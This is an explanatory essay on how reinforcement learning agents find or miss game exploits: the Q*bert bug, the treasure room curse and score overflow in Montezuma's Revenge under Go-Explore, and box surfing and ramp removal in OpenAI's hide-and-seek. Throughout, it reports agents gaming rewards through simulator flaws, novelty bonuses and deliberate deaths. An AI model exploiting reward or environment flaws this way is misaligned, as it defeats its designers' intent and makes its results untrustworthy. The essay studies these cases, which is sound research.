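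### Random actions and random weights

DQN's random actions make long, exact sequences hard to complete. Q\*bert has six useful joystick actions. An agent that picks at random 5 per cent of the time will still choose its intended action in one in six of those picks, so it departs from its plan in 4.17 per cent of decisions. Its chance of completing a fixed sequence of 100 actions is 0.9583^100, or about 1.4 per cent. At 10 per cent randomness, the level DQN used in training in 2013, the chance is about 1 in 6,000.

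The calculation is pessimistic because not every decision matters. Moving the joystick while Q\*bert is mid-hop probably does nothing. If only 20 of the 100 decisions matter, the agent with 5 per cent randomness completes the sequence 43 per cent of the time.

Even a 1.4 per cent chance of completing the sequence in each game would be enough for an agent that already prefers the right sequence. A budget of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, or 50,000 games of 1,000 decisions each, and the agent would complete the sequence in about 700 of them. Finding the sequence in the first place is harder.

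If the agent's preferred play differs from the winning sequence in just one of the 100 actions, it plays the winning sequence about once in 8,000 games. It must pick the one missing action at random, which has probability 0.05 ÷ 6, and take its preferred action the other 99 times. If its preferred play differs in three actions, it succeeds about once in 107 million games. Each additional difference makes success roughly a hundred times rarer. An agent that can improve its play one action at a time avoids this problem, but the bug seems to give no reward until the whole sequence is complete.

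Noise in the weights can change several decisions at once, so three differences may be no less likely than one if the same change in the weights produces all of them. Such a change may not exist, and the same noise can also spoil decisions that were already right. Plappert and colleagues tested weight noise on a simple chain of positions, not on this bug.

Later agents reduced the difficulty without giving up random actions. Agent57 runs 256 copies of the player at once, each with its own level of randomness. The most random copy acts at random 40 per cent of the time, those in the middle about 1 per cent, and the least random 0.03 per cent. The least random copy would complete a fixed 100-action sequence about 98 per cent of the time, which helps the agent repeat a long trick once it has learned one. Finding the trick still depends on the more random copies, or on the extra reward that Agent57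 gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations.

### What sticky actions do to precise timing

Sticky actions put the randomness in the game instead of the agent. In the usual setting, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 on every frame. Toromanoff and colleagues adopted this setting from Machado and colleagues, who had found that it badly hurt an algorithm that relied on the game's lack of randomness but did little harm to DQN.

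With sticky actions, an agent's change of direction takes effect on the first frame 75 per cent of the time and by the second frame 94 per cent of the time. An exploit that requires ten changes, each on exactly the right frame, would work in 5.6 per cent of attempts (0.75^10). If each change can come one frame late, it would work in 52 per cent. Sticky actions therefore suppress exploits that need frame-perfect play much more than exploits that tolerate a short delay.

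We don't know how precisely the Q\*bert bug must be timed. The Freiburg policy succeeded in 8 of 30 games, which suggests that the timing is tight. But a player reproduced the bug by hand, and people can't reliably time their moves to a single frame, so the bug probably doesn't require that much precision.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports MEME's scores on many games with and without sticky actions, so its results show how sticky actions affect a single agent. The scores are given as means and spreads after a billion frames.

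| Game | Sticky actions off | Sticky actions on |
|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 476,540 ± 518,480 | 208,167 ± 2,715 |
| Chopper Command | 912,225 ± 112,907 | 181,574 ± 342,149 |
| Q\*bert | 238,454 ± 272,387 | 328,687 ± 257,053 |

In Kung-Fu Master, turning the setting on more than halved the mean score and removed nearly all the variation between runs. A few runs may have found a trick that depends on exact timing, which would explain both changes, but the paper's scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

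Q\*bert shows no such drop. MEME's mean score was higher with sticky actions on, though with six runs and spreads this large the difference could easily be chance. MEME's method for scoring highly on Q\*bert still works with small random delays, so it is somewhat more likely to be ordinary play or baiting than a trick that needs a precise pause.

Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, but at the same time they stopped ending episodes when the agent lost a life and gave it all 18 joystick actions. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2 per cent of the human record to 2.6 per cent. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

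### Where evolution strategies get stuck

Evolution strategies also miss better ways to play some games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that most of their runs on Seaquest and Enduro settled on similar poor strategies.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. The evolved agent dives to the bottom and shoots left and right, occasionally hitting something, until its oxygen runs out. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent accelerates in the middle of the road and sometimes runs into the car ahead and bounces back. Both strategies are easy to reach and much better than random play. The team thinks this makes them hard to escape, since a small change to the weights rarely improves play.

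In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the best policy learned to open a hole at one side and send the ball through it to bounce around behind the wall. This is also the best strategy that reinforcement learning agents have found. But the policy did this only from some starting positions, and from others it soon lost the game. Its mean score was 106, with a standard deviation of 158.

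The table compares the five-hour evolution runs with two reinforcement learning agents from Fan's review. The human figure is the average player's score, which researchers commonly use as a baseline.

| Game | Canonical ES, three runs | OpenAI's ES, three runs | Rainbow | IMPALA | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 947; 1,203; 2,850 | 960; 1,040; 1,424 | 15,899 | 1,753 | 42,055 |
| Enduro | 69; 77; 87 | 58; 80; 115 | 2,126 | 0 | 861 |
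| Breakout | 13; 80; 106 | 14; 19; 26 | 418 | 787 | 31 |

Rainbow did far better than evolution on all three games, but IMPALA scored less on Seaquest than the best evolution run and zero on Enduro, where LASER also scored zero. Reinforcement learning agents can therefore get stuck too, and the Freiburg team's contrast between evolution and reinforcement learning depends a good deal on which agent is compared.

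In 2017, Edoardo Conti and colleagues proposed improving evolution strategies with novelty search, which rewards a policy for behaving differently from earlier ones as well as for its score. A run that has settled on diving and shooting is therefore rewarded for trying another approach. They also trained several different policies at once and gave more resources to the promising ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite these results as an improvement and suggest that keeping several policies could reduce the large differences between their own runs.

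The simplest miss on record belongs to DQN. In Centipede, a shooting game, Stephen Kelly and Malcolm Heywood, who evolve small game-playing programs, found that an agent could score 12,890 by holding the joystick up and to the right with the fire button pressed for the whole game. They gave DQN's published score as 8,390. Holding that one position also beats Rainbow's 8,167, IMPALA's 11,050 and the human baseline of 12,017 in Fan's tables. (It is nowhere near the limit of the game, since LASER scored 292,792.)

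The trick breaks no rule and needs no timing. An evolution strategy would probably find it quickly, since Salimans and colleagues had to correct theirs for a tendency to press a single button. DQN changes its play one action at a time, so it would hold one position for an entire game only if it happened to predict the highest value for that action on every screen. Holding each joystick action for one whole game would take 18 games.

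## Which methods found the bugs in Montezuma's Revenge?

In Centipede, an agent could find the trick that beat DQN by trying each joystick position for one whole game. The best-documented exploit in Montezuma's Revenge is much harder to find because it works only in the treasure room at the end of each level. The player gets there by moving through a series of chambers, collecting keys and gems while avoiding enemies and traps. For years almost no algorithm reached a treasure room, and one that never does cannot find the exploit, however it handles rewards and lost lives.

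### Why random play scores almost nothing

The game's first reward is a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to it into five steps: climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key by luck is the product of the chances of completing each step, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million decisions. A budget of 200 million frames allows 50 million decisions, so an agent that played at random throughout would collect about 100 rewards.

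Later rewards are even harder to reach, because the player may need to get hundreds of actions right between one and the next. Salimans and Chen illustrate the problem with a toy game called the blind cliff walk. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. The game is like the corridor in the two-room game, but without the distracting bell. An agent acting at random still needs on the order of 2^N steps to cross a cliff with N positions, which is more than a billion for N = 30.

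*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) lists the scores of 25 earlier algorithms that learned the game without human demonstrations. All but two scored below the human average of 4,753. The table shows some of these scores.

| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 0 |
| A3C | 67 |
| Rainbow | 154 |
| Ape-X, a DQN descendant spread over many machines | 2,500 |
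| A3C with a counting bonus | 1,127 |
| DQN with a counting bonus | 3,705 |
| PPO with random network distillation, a novelty bonus | 11,347 |
| PPO with a bonus based on the character's position | 11,540 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Human expert | 34,900 |

Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard algorithms without a bonus failed to finish the first level even with up to 22 billion frames of play. These agents never reached the treasure room, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have missed its bug for other reasons too.

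### What exploration bonuses added

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the algorithm adds when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. The simplest kind shrinks with each visit to the same place. If the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. An Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so later methods replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar the screen is. Random network distillation, for example, trains one network to copy the output of another that never changes. A large copying error suggests that the screen is new.

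A counting bonus raised DQN's score from 0 to 3,705 and A3C's from 67 to 1,127. (Salimans and Chen credit a 2016 counting method with 6,600 points, where Ecoffet and colleagues give 3,705.) Random network distillation finished the first level in 10 per cent of its runs, so a few agents were passing through the treasure room. They don't seem to have stayed there long. Gems in that room are worth 1,000 points each, and the highest score that Ecoffet and colleagues found for any bonus method was 17,500, so the agent could have collected at most 17 gems, even if it had earned nothing anywhere else.

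Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why exploration driven by bonuses stalls. They call the first detachment. A bonus shrinks as the agent collects it, so an agent that has explored half of one maze may wander into a second maze and use up the bonus there. By then it has probably forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half of the first maze, and the route no longer gives it any bonus.

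The second is derailment. To get beyond a distant place, the agent must first return to it, but the random actions it needs for exploring disrupt any long, exact sequence of moves, including the return trip.

These were hypotheses in 2019. *First return, then explore* later gave some evidence for derailment, though from a simulated robot arm and not from Atari. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf, with a counting bonus to encourage exploration. In all 20 analysed runs, the arm discovered how to touch and grip the object, but in 18 of them it gripped the object at least ten times less often than it touched it. Gripping earned a larger bonus because it was rare, but the arm could not reliably get back to it. None of the runs with the bonus ever earned the real reward.

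### A key that comes back

Salimans and Chen avoided the long trip to the reward by starting the agent close to it. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Training began near the end of that recording, and an ordinary algorithm, PPO, learned to play from there. Whenever at least 20 per cent of its games matched the recorded score for the remaining part, the starting point moved slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. On a blind cliff with N positions, the method needs on the order of N² steps instead of 2^N, or about 900 steps for 30 positions.

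The agent had to score at least as well as the recording from each starting point but didn't have to copy it, so it could improve on the human's route. It finished with 74,500 points after picking up extra diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used it to take a different route from the recorded one. Its trainers had not known that this was possible.

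Salimans and Chen call the returning key a feature of the game. That seems more accurate than calling it a bug, since an item that comes back after a certain time looks like a deliberate timer. If it is a feature, the agent's detour is at most a legal strategy that its trainers had not expected. It would be an exploit only if the designers had not meant players to use the second key that way.

The example comes from a single run. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which was too expensive to repeat, so we don't know how often the method finds the bug. The policy was also fragile with sticky actions, which cut its average score to about 10,000, though idle moves at the start did little harm.

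### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore does without the human recording. Its first phase uses no neural network at all. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks a situation from the archive, with a preference for those it has rarely tried.
2. It returns to that situation without any random actions along the way.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
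4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the moves that led to them.

The program avoids detachment by remembering every situation it has reached, and avoids derailment by returning to one before exploring from it. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey. Screens that then look the same count as one situation, which Ecoffet and colleagues call a cell. If the program reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, the new route replaces the old one.

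The return trip is instant because the program saves the emulator's state with each cell and reloads it. Runs that finished the first level needed 640 million frames on average, and would have needed about 33 billion if the program had replayed all the moves each time. Other researchers questioned whether reloading was fair. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that most training takes place in simulators, which can save and restore their state, and that only the finished policy has to cope with randomness.

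The first phase produces fixed lists of moves, which fail as soon as the game's timing changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy with Salimans and Chen's method, replacing the human recording with Go-Explore's best games and adding random idle moves and sticky actions. Training from one recording worked in only 40 per cent of attempts. With ten recordings per policy, all five attempts succeeded, and the resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, more than the human expert in the table.

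### The treasure room curse

The game normally moves the player from the treasure room to the next level after a short time. If the player first performs a certain sequence of actions, the player stays in the room, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing indefinitely for the player to collect. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this bug, the "treasure room curse", as little known, and cite a hobbyist list of oddities in Atari games. Players had therefore found it before Go-Explore did, as they had found baiting in Q\*bert.

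The team ran the first phase 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each. Fifty-seven runs finished the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring game used the curse.

Go-Explore's best game used the bug in 51 per cent of all runs and in 89 per cent of the runs that got past the first level. Most of the runs whose best game didn't use the bug never finished that level. Both percentages are based on many more runs than the Q\*bert result, in which one of three runs found the bug.

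The true discovery rate may be higher than 51 per cent, because in the other six successful runs the program may have triggered the curse in a game other than its best. If every visit to the treasure room in a run ended in the curse, that run would never have reached the second level and would presumably be among the 43 that failed.

Go-Explore's rules help explain why the bug was so common. Each time the program takes another gem, it reaches a known cell with a higher score than before, so it saves the new route and resets its count of how often it has chosen that cell as a starting point. With the team's settings, a cell visited many times but never chosen gets a weight of about 4.2 in the next draw, compared with about 1 for a cell chosen many times. Each gem therefore makes the program roughly four times as likely to start next from the treasure room as from a cell it has often chosen.

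A second version of Go-Explore shows how much this depends on the settings. The team used some knowledge of the game to define its cells, which recorded the character's position, room, level and keys. The program also favored the highest level it had reached, multiplying a cell's weight by 0.1 for every level it was behind. Once the program reached level 8, the first treasure room had one ten-millionth of its normal weight.

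The version with knowledge of the game finished at least seven levels in each of its 50 runs. None of its best games used the curse. Ecoffet and colleagues write that these runs spent less time exploiting the bug, which suggests that some of them triggered it. But the program gained more by moving on. Its best games averaged 148,220 points, while those of the version without that knowledge averaged 57,439, even with the curse.

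### What the team did with the bug

Ecoffet and colleagues removed the cursed games before the second phase so that the bug would not inflate their results. A player under the curse cannot leave the treasure room, so a game that has reached the highest level in the archive cannot have triggered the curse on an earlier level. The team therefore discarded every game that had ended on a lower level and kept the best of the rest. Each of the 57 successful runs still had a usable game, so the archive had preserved an ordinary route out of the room even in the 51 runs where a cursed game had scored more.

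The filter also means that no neural network trained on the curse, so the finished policies don't show whether an agent could trigger it reliably with sticky actions on. A list of moves found in a perfectly repeatable game proves that the bug exists, but not that a policy could use it under normal test conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate a similar weakness in their method with an invented example of a robot that has to cross a busy road. In a repeatable simulation, the program would eventually find a lucky dash through the traffic and choose it over the longer route across a bridge, although no policy could repeat the dash safely. In the same way, Go-Explore's first phase could find some exploits that depend on exact timing, and its second phase could fail to turn them into a policy.

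*First return, then explore* reports a first-phase score of 24,758 points after 2 billion frames for the version without knowledge of the game, much lower than the 57,439 points after 1.2 billion frames in 2019. The curse may account for some of the drop, because the later experiments counted a score only if the game had ended, and a player who stays in the treasure room indefinitely may not reach an ending. But the team changed other things, including how the program groups screens into cells. They also write that scores at the end of a game are usually close to the highest in the archive, which counts against the curse as an explanation.

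### Two bugs that cost the agent points

The later experiments uncovered two more bugs. Neither is an exploit, because both made it harder for the agent to score.

The first bug is an overflow in the score, which returns to zero when it passes one million. The Arcade Learning Environment calculates the reward from the change in score, so it gave the agent a reward of minus one million just as the agent reached a record score. An algorithm that kept rewards at full size would have learned to avoid that moment, while one that clipped them would have received a reward of −1.

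The team fixed the software, and agents with knowledge of the game then averaged 1,731,645 points. Without the time limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that no earlier work had come close to triggering the overflow, which is true except for their own 2019 agent, which scored 18,003,200 in its best game. The highest of the earlier scores they list, including those of agents that learned from humans, was Salimans and Chen's 74,500. Human players had also passed a million (the world record at the time was 1,219,200), but they were not relying on the research software to calculate their rewards.

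Other games seem to have the same score limit. In the first phase, Go-Explore averaged 999,500 in Asterix, 999,900 in Road Runner, 999,990 in Frostbite and 999,999 in Video Pinball, with five runs per game. It averaged 999,975 in Q\*bert, where scores appear to come in multiples of 25. That is the largest multiple of 25 below one million, so all five runs probably hit the limit. Whether Go-Explore earned its Q\*bert points through the blinking-platform bug, baiting or ordinary play can't be determined from the score.

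The second bug prevents a player with no spare lives from moving on from the treasure room to the next level. It occurs in the research software's version of Montezuma's Revenge but not in the original game.

The bug mattered for a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy to play its way back to a chosen cell instead of reloading a saved state. This agent learned to die on purpose as a shortcut, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck. The team therefore ended the agent's episodes at the first death. The 2019 version never ran into the bug because its first-phase episodes already ended when the character died, a rule the researchers had chosen to make it easier to track which room the character was in.

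Researchers had been using the Arcade Learning Environment since 2012, and Montezuma's Revenge was one of its best-known tests of exploration, but the team described these two bugs only in 2020. The game's popularity had not helped much because almost all the play took place in the early rooms of the first level. An agent needs to finish a level to encounter the last-life bug and score a million points to encounter the overflow, so billions of frames from agents that could do neither could not expose these bugs. Hobbyists who knew the cartridge well could not have reported the last-life bug either, because it isn't in the original game.

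### A tree search that follows the score

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces Go-With-Uncertainty, which also explores without training a policy but replaces Go-Explore's archive with a group of games played side by side. The method adapts Go-With-The-Winner, a 1994 technique that looks for the deepest branches of a tree by sending many searchers down it at once and moving any that hit a dead end to the position of one that has not.

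Each searcher, called a particle, is one copy of the game, and a group may contain 32 of them. In each step, every particle plays a short burst of random actions, usually between 3 and 20. It stops early if it earns a reward, so that it cannot die before the program has saved its progress. The program then picks the surviving particle with the most points as the winner. If several are tied, it picks the one in the least familiar situation, as measured by random network distillation. Any particle that has died restarts from a copy of the winner's game, while the others continue from where they are. After a random number of steps, the whole group moves to the current winner's position.

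If every particle dies in the same step, the program returns to a saved point up to 20 steps earlier. This gives the group a chance to escape a situation where death was already unavoidable. The program can also count the loss of a single life as death, which can make the search considerably more efficient.

The method uses the same novelty signal as the earlier bonus agent, but only to help choose which game to copy. The bonus agent had to keep retraining its policy as the bonus shifted from place to place. Mhammedi and Cohan report that their search finds high-scoring games with about a tenth of the play that standard bonus methods need. They then turn those games into policies with backward training, as Go-Explore does. They claim that, among methods without game-specific knowledge, theirs gets the best results by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge and two other hard-to-explore games,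 Pitfall! and Venture.

This search should be very sensitive to any loop that keeps giving points, because it picks the winner by points first. Suppose one particle triggers the treasure room curse. Its burst ends as soon as it takes a gem, and if that puts it 1,000 points ahead, it becomes the winner. Particles that die then restart in the same room, and the rest of the group joins them at the next regrouping. From then on, a particle that leads by taking gems will keep winning unless another finds points faster elsewhere. Novelty only breaks ties, so it cannot move the group away.

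Go-Explore can recover from a loop like this more easily because every cell in its archive always has some chance of being selected, so it continues to explore other places while the treasure room keeps giving points. Mhammedi and Cohan's program saves memory by deleting any saved state that no current particle descends from, and it returns to earlier states only when all the particles die. In a room where the player is safe, that may never happen. Anyone running this search on a game with a safe, endless source of points would probably have to find the loop and block it before the search could get any further.

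## Why did box surfing appear only after 380 million games?

The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge works the same way in every game, so a program that finds the endless gems has no reason to stop collecting them. In a competitive game, the opponent is also learning, and its progress can make an exploit worthwhile or useless. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment shows both effects. The simulator allowed agents to ride on boxes from the first game, but they didn't learn to until about 380 million games into training.

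### The game and the training

Two teams play in a square arena with boxes, ramps and walls. A physics program called MuJoCo calculates how solid objects move and collide. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team has one to three agents and each game lasts 240 moves. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to prepare.

Neither team scores during the preparation phase. On each later move, the hiders get a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. With 144 scoring moves, a team's total can range from −144 to 144. Agents also get a penalty for going too far outside the play area. OpenAI stresses that agents get no reward for touching the objects.

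Agents move by applying a force to themselves. They can also lock a nearby object in place or grab it, which ties it to them until they let go. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The team trained the agents with PPO and self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. Both were standard methods, so the surprising behaviour didn't depend on an unusual algorithm. Computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski told Quanta Magazine that he saw nothing groundbreaking in the methods after earlier successes in Dota 2 and StarCraft.

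### Six stages

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six strategies that appeared one after another. An autocurriculum is a series of increasingly hard problems that agents create for each other as they improve.

| Stage | Team that adapts | Strategy | Games played when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and walls, and locking them | 25 million |
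| 3 | Seekers | Moving a ramp to the shelter and climbing in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Box surfing | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking the boxes before building a shelter | 458 million |

The counts for stages 3 and 4 are sums of intervals. The hiders built shelters after roughly 25 million games, the seekers used ramps after another 75 million, and the hiders defended against ramps 10 million games later. Quanta Magazine gives the same intervals and the same 458 million games for the final stage, but puts surfing at almost 390 million.

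Elsewhere the team writes that its default setup needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion frames over 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. The two counts agree, since 132.3 million games of 240 moves make 31.75 billion frames. The team does not explain why 132.3 million is about a fifth more than 110 million.

The two numbers probably measure different things. The 110 million is a sum of rounded figures for when each strategy began to appear. The 132.3 million comes from an experiment on training scale, which needed a definite criterion for when a run had reached ramp defence, and a strategy takes time to become established after it first appears. Differences between runs could also explain some of the gap.

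The paper plots three seeds, but its text gives only one set of counts, not the point at which each seed reached each stage. It doesn't report that any seed failed to discover surfing, or that all three discovered it at about the same time. The 380 million is best read as an approximate figure for the experiment as a whole.

By either count for ramp defence, the agents played roughly twice as many games between ramp defence and surfing as they had played before ramp defence. If the later games ran at the same speed as the earlier ones, the default setup would have needed about four days of training to reach surfing.

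### How a seeker rides a box

An agent can push itself even when it is off the floor, so a seeker that stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself will move the box and ride along.

A real person could not surf a box this way, because they could push themselves forward only by pushing backward on the box with their feet, and the two forces would cancel. The simulator pushes the agent forward without applying an opposite force to the box, so nothing cancels the push.

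*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected AI behaviour, describes surfing as a bug in the physics simulator. According to the OpenAI explanation it quotes, however, surfing resulted from how the agents move. The team had given the agents bodies that could push themselves through the air because this was a simple way to make them move, and the simulator, MuJoCo, calculated their motion correctly.

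Surfing lets a seeker move fast while high enough to see over walls. Bowen Baker, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this behavior.

### Why surfing paid only after the ramps were locked

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. To surf, a seeker has to take a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. While the ramps can still be moved, taking one to the shelter and climbing in is easier.

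Suppose, using invented travel times, that the hiders have a good shelter and a seeker takes 60 of the 144 scoring moves to get inside with a ramp, but 100 by surfing. Either way, the seeker keeps the hiders in view from then on.

| What the seeker does | Moves without seeing a hider | Moves with a hider in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays outside the shelter | 144 | 0 | −144 |
| Carries a ramp to the shelter | 60 | 84 | 24 |
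| Surfs there on a box | 100 | 44 | −56 |

A seeker that can carry a ramp scores 80 points less by surfing than by carrying it, so training would steer it away from surfing even if it discovered the trick by accident. Once the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, the seeker can't carry one, and surfing scores 88 points more than staying outside.

The hiders defended themselves by locking the ramps in place, but the seekers could still climb them. The seekers then learned to bring boxes to the locked ramps.

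This explains why surfing came after ramp defence but not why it took another 250 to 270 million games. The sources give no reason. A likely one is that surfing requires a long sequence of actions. A seeker that takes a box to the ramp but never climbs the ramp, or climbs it but doesn't grab the box, will usually score no better than one that did nothing. The same problem kept random play from reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge. It may be less severe here, since a seeker standing on a box might see over a nearby wall and get some reward before it has learned to ride the box.

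### Self-play as a source of pressure

A local optimum in an Atari game doesn't change, so an agent that has learned to dive and shoot in Seaquest will keep earning the same score for it. In hide-and-seek, every point for one team is a point lost by the other, so when one team finds a strategy that works well, the other is rewarded for learning to counter it. Climbing in with a ramp, for example, worked well for the seekers for about 10 million games.

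The same pressure can remove an exploit without anyone correcting the simulator. After the seekers learned to surf, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, which kept the seekers from riding the boxes.

Surfing therefore worked only from about 380 million games to about 458 million. The simulator had the same flaw throughout, but someone who trained the agents for 300 million games and watched them play would have seen no surfing. Someone who trained them for 500 million and watched only the finished policies might have seen none either, just hiders locking boxes for no obvious reason.

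The team nearly missed box surfing. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that the researchers had originally believed ramp defence would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they suspected at that point that the program had run its course. If they had stopped the run there, they would have recorded four strategies that looked like the complete set, none of which uses the flaw behind box surfing.

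### What kept agents from progressing

The team changed several parts of the setup to see what the sequence of strategies depended on. Most of these tests checked whether the agents reached ramp defence, so they show what can prevent surfing but not what makes it more likely.

PPO collects a batch of experience, updates the policy, and then collects a new batch. The default batch was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive moves, or 640,000 moves. Runs with batches of 32,000 chunks or more all needed similar numbers of games to reach ramp defence, though larger batches took far fewer hours. Runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks did not reach it within the number of episodes OpenAI allotted them, so longer runs might have succeeded.

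Larger batches probably help because they make each update less noisy. An agent makes 240 moves in a full game, so a batch of 64,000 chunks holds about 2,670 games of one agent's play, and a batch of 8,000 holds about 330. A useful trick that an agent performs in one game out of a thousand will appear in 93 per cent of the large batches but only 28 per cent of the small ones. Random variation in ordinary play can therefore obscure the trick's effect on the small-batch policy much more easily.

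PPO uses a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO compares this prediction with what happens to determine whether an action was good. During training, OpenAI gave this network information about everything in the arena, including objects the agent could not see. When the team limited the network to the agent's own view, the agents never got past using ramps.

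That result makes sense given the timing of the rewards. A hider locks a ramp during the preparation phase, when nobody earns a reward, and the benefit comes only when the seekers fail to get in. A value function that receives the ramps' positions as input can predict the benefit as soon as the hider locks one. A network with a limited view has less information for that prediction if the ramp is hidden behind a wall.

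**Variety in the arenas.** The team normally changed the number of agents and the layout of the walls and objects from game to game. With the walls removed, the agents went through only two or four stages, depending on the variant. If the stages kept their usual order, even the four-stage variants would have ended at ramp defence, before surfing. The paper reports that agents trained with less variety sometimes settled on cruder strategies, such as hiders running away with a box as a shield.

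This is the clearest evidence that surfing depends on the design of the game as well as on the algorithm, because the agents in arenas without walls could also push themselves through the air.

### Agents driven by exploration bonuses

OpenAI also trained agents that had no opponents to beat and got their reward from the kind of counting bonus that helped DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

In one version, the program counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, so an agent earned its bonus by moving boxes to new places. In another, it counted all the information that the hide-and-seek agents received. The agents moved objects without any apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects as the program counted more things. When the program counted everything, almost any change made a situation new, so an agent could earn the bonus without going near a box.

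OpenAI doesn't report that any of these agents surfed. One could have ridden a box by chance, since riding also moves it to a new place, but the bonus gave the agent no reason to prefer riding to dragging. The hide-and-seek agents did have a reason, because they had a shelter to get into.

An agent can also exploit the exploration bonus itself rather than a flaw in the game. In one of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new screens. It soon left the starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing screens that counted as new. The agent earned more reward by watching them than by travelling to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a screen to differ more from earlier ones before it counted as new.

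### Other exploits in the arena

Box surfing was one of four behaviours that OpenAI listed as surprising. Packt Hub repeats the list in its report on the experiment.

In endless running, a hider takes a box and runs away with it for the rest of the game. According to Packt Hub's list, this happened in rare cases when the reward did not include a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues describe it as a feature of the earliest versions, in which the arena had no boundaries. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it, and they always won because the seekers could never make up their head start. The two accounts disagree on how often this happened, perhaps because they refer to different versions. The "wall" may have been one of the long boxes that the agents could carry.

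Endless running was a legal strategy that did not depend on a physics error. It made the game pointless because the seekers could not counter it. Self-play could not correct this, so the researchers had to add walls and a penalty for going too far out.

Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps. By pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This one does exploit MuJoCo's handling of contact between objects. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently did not always stop ramps from going through them.

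Removing ramps is a better defence than locking them, because a seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box. If hiders had always removed every ramp, seekers could not have surfed, and the flaw that makes surfing possible might never have been discovered. One exploit can prevent the discovery of another in this way, though there is no report that this happened.

The seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post quoted in The Sociable.

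Box surfing is the only one of the four exploits for which OpenAI gives a game count. OpenAI does not say how many runs produced endless running, ramp removal or launching.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The closest replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. Yi Wu worked on both this project and OpenAI's. The team used the same environment settings, network and PPO settings as OpenAI. Its agents progressed in the same order, from running and chasing to locking boxes, then using ramps, then locking ramps, and they reached ramp locking up to five times faster than OpenAI's had. The team also tried other publicly available training systems, but none could handle the necessary batches of 320,000 moves.

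The replication by Mei and colleagues stopped at ramp defence, where OpenAI's researchers had first expected the strategies to end. Mei and colleagues describe the original experiment as having discovered four stages, and they report no surfing. Their replication therefore supports OpenAI's account up to ramp defence but provides no evidence about later strategies. Time was probably not the obstacle, because at five times OpenAI's speed, reaching ramp defence would take about seven hours and reaching 380 million games about 20.

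The researchers also doubled the size of the arena. With the same hardware, agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps in the larger arena, where they had to find them within the same preparation phase. Surfing might also take longer to appear there, since a seeker would have to move a box farther, but nobody has reported a run long enough to find out.

A smaller version of the game has two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders start inside a room, and the seeker starts outside. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages for this version, ending with ramp defence. Longer training might not produce surfing here, because the hiders block the door with the only box and lock the box in place, leaving the seeker without one to ride.

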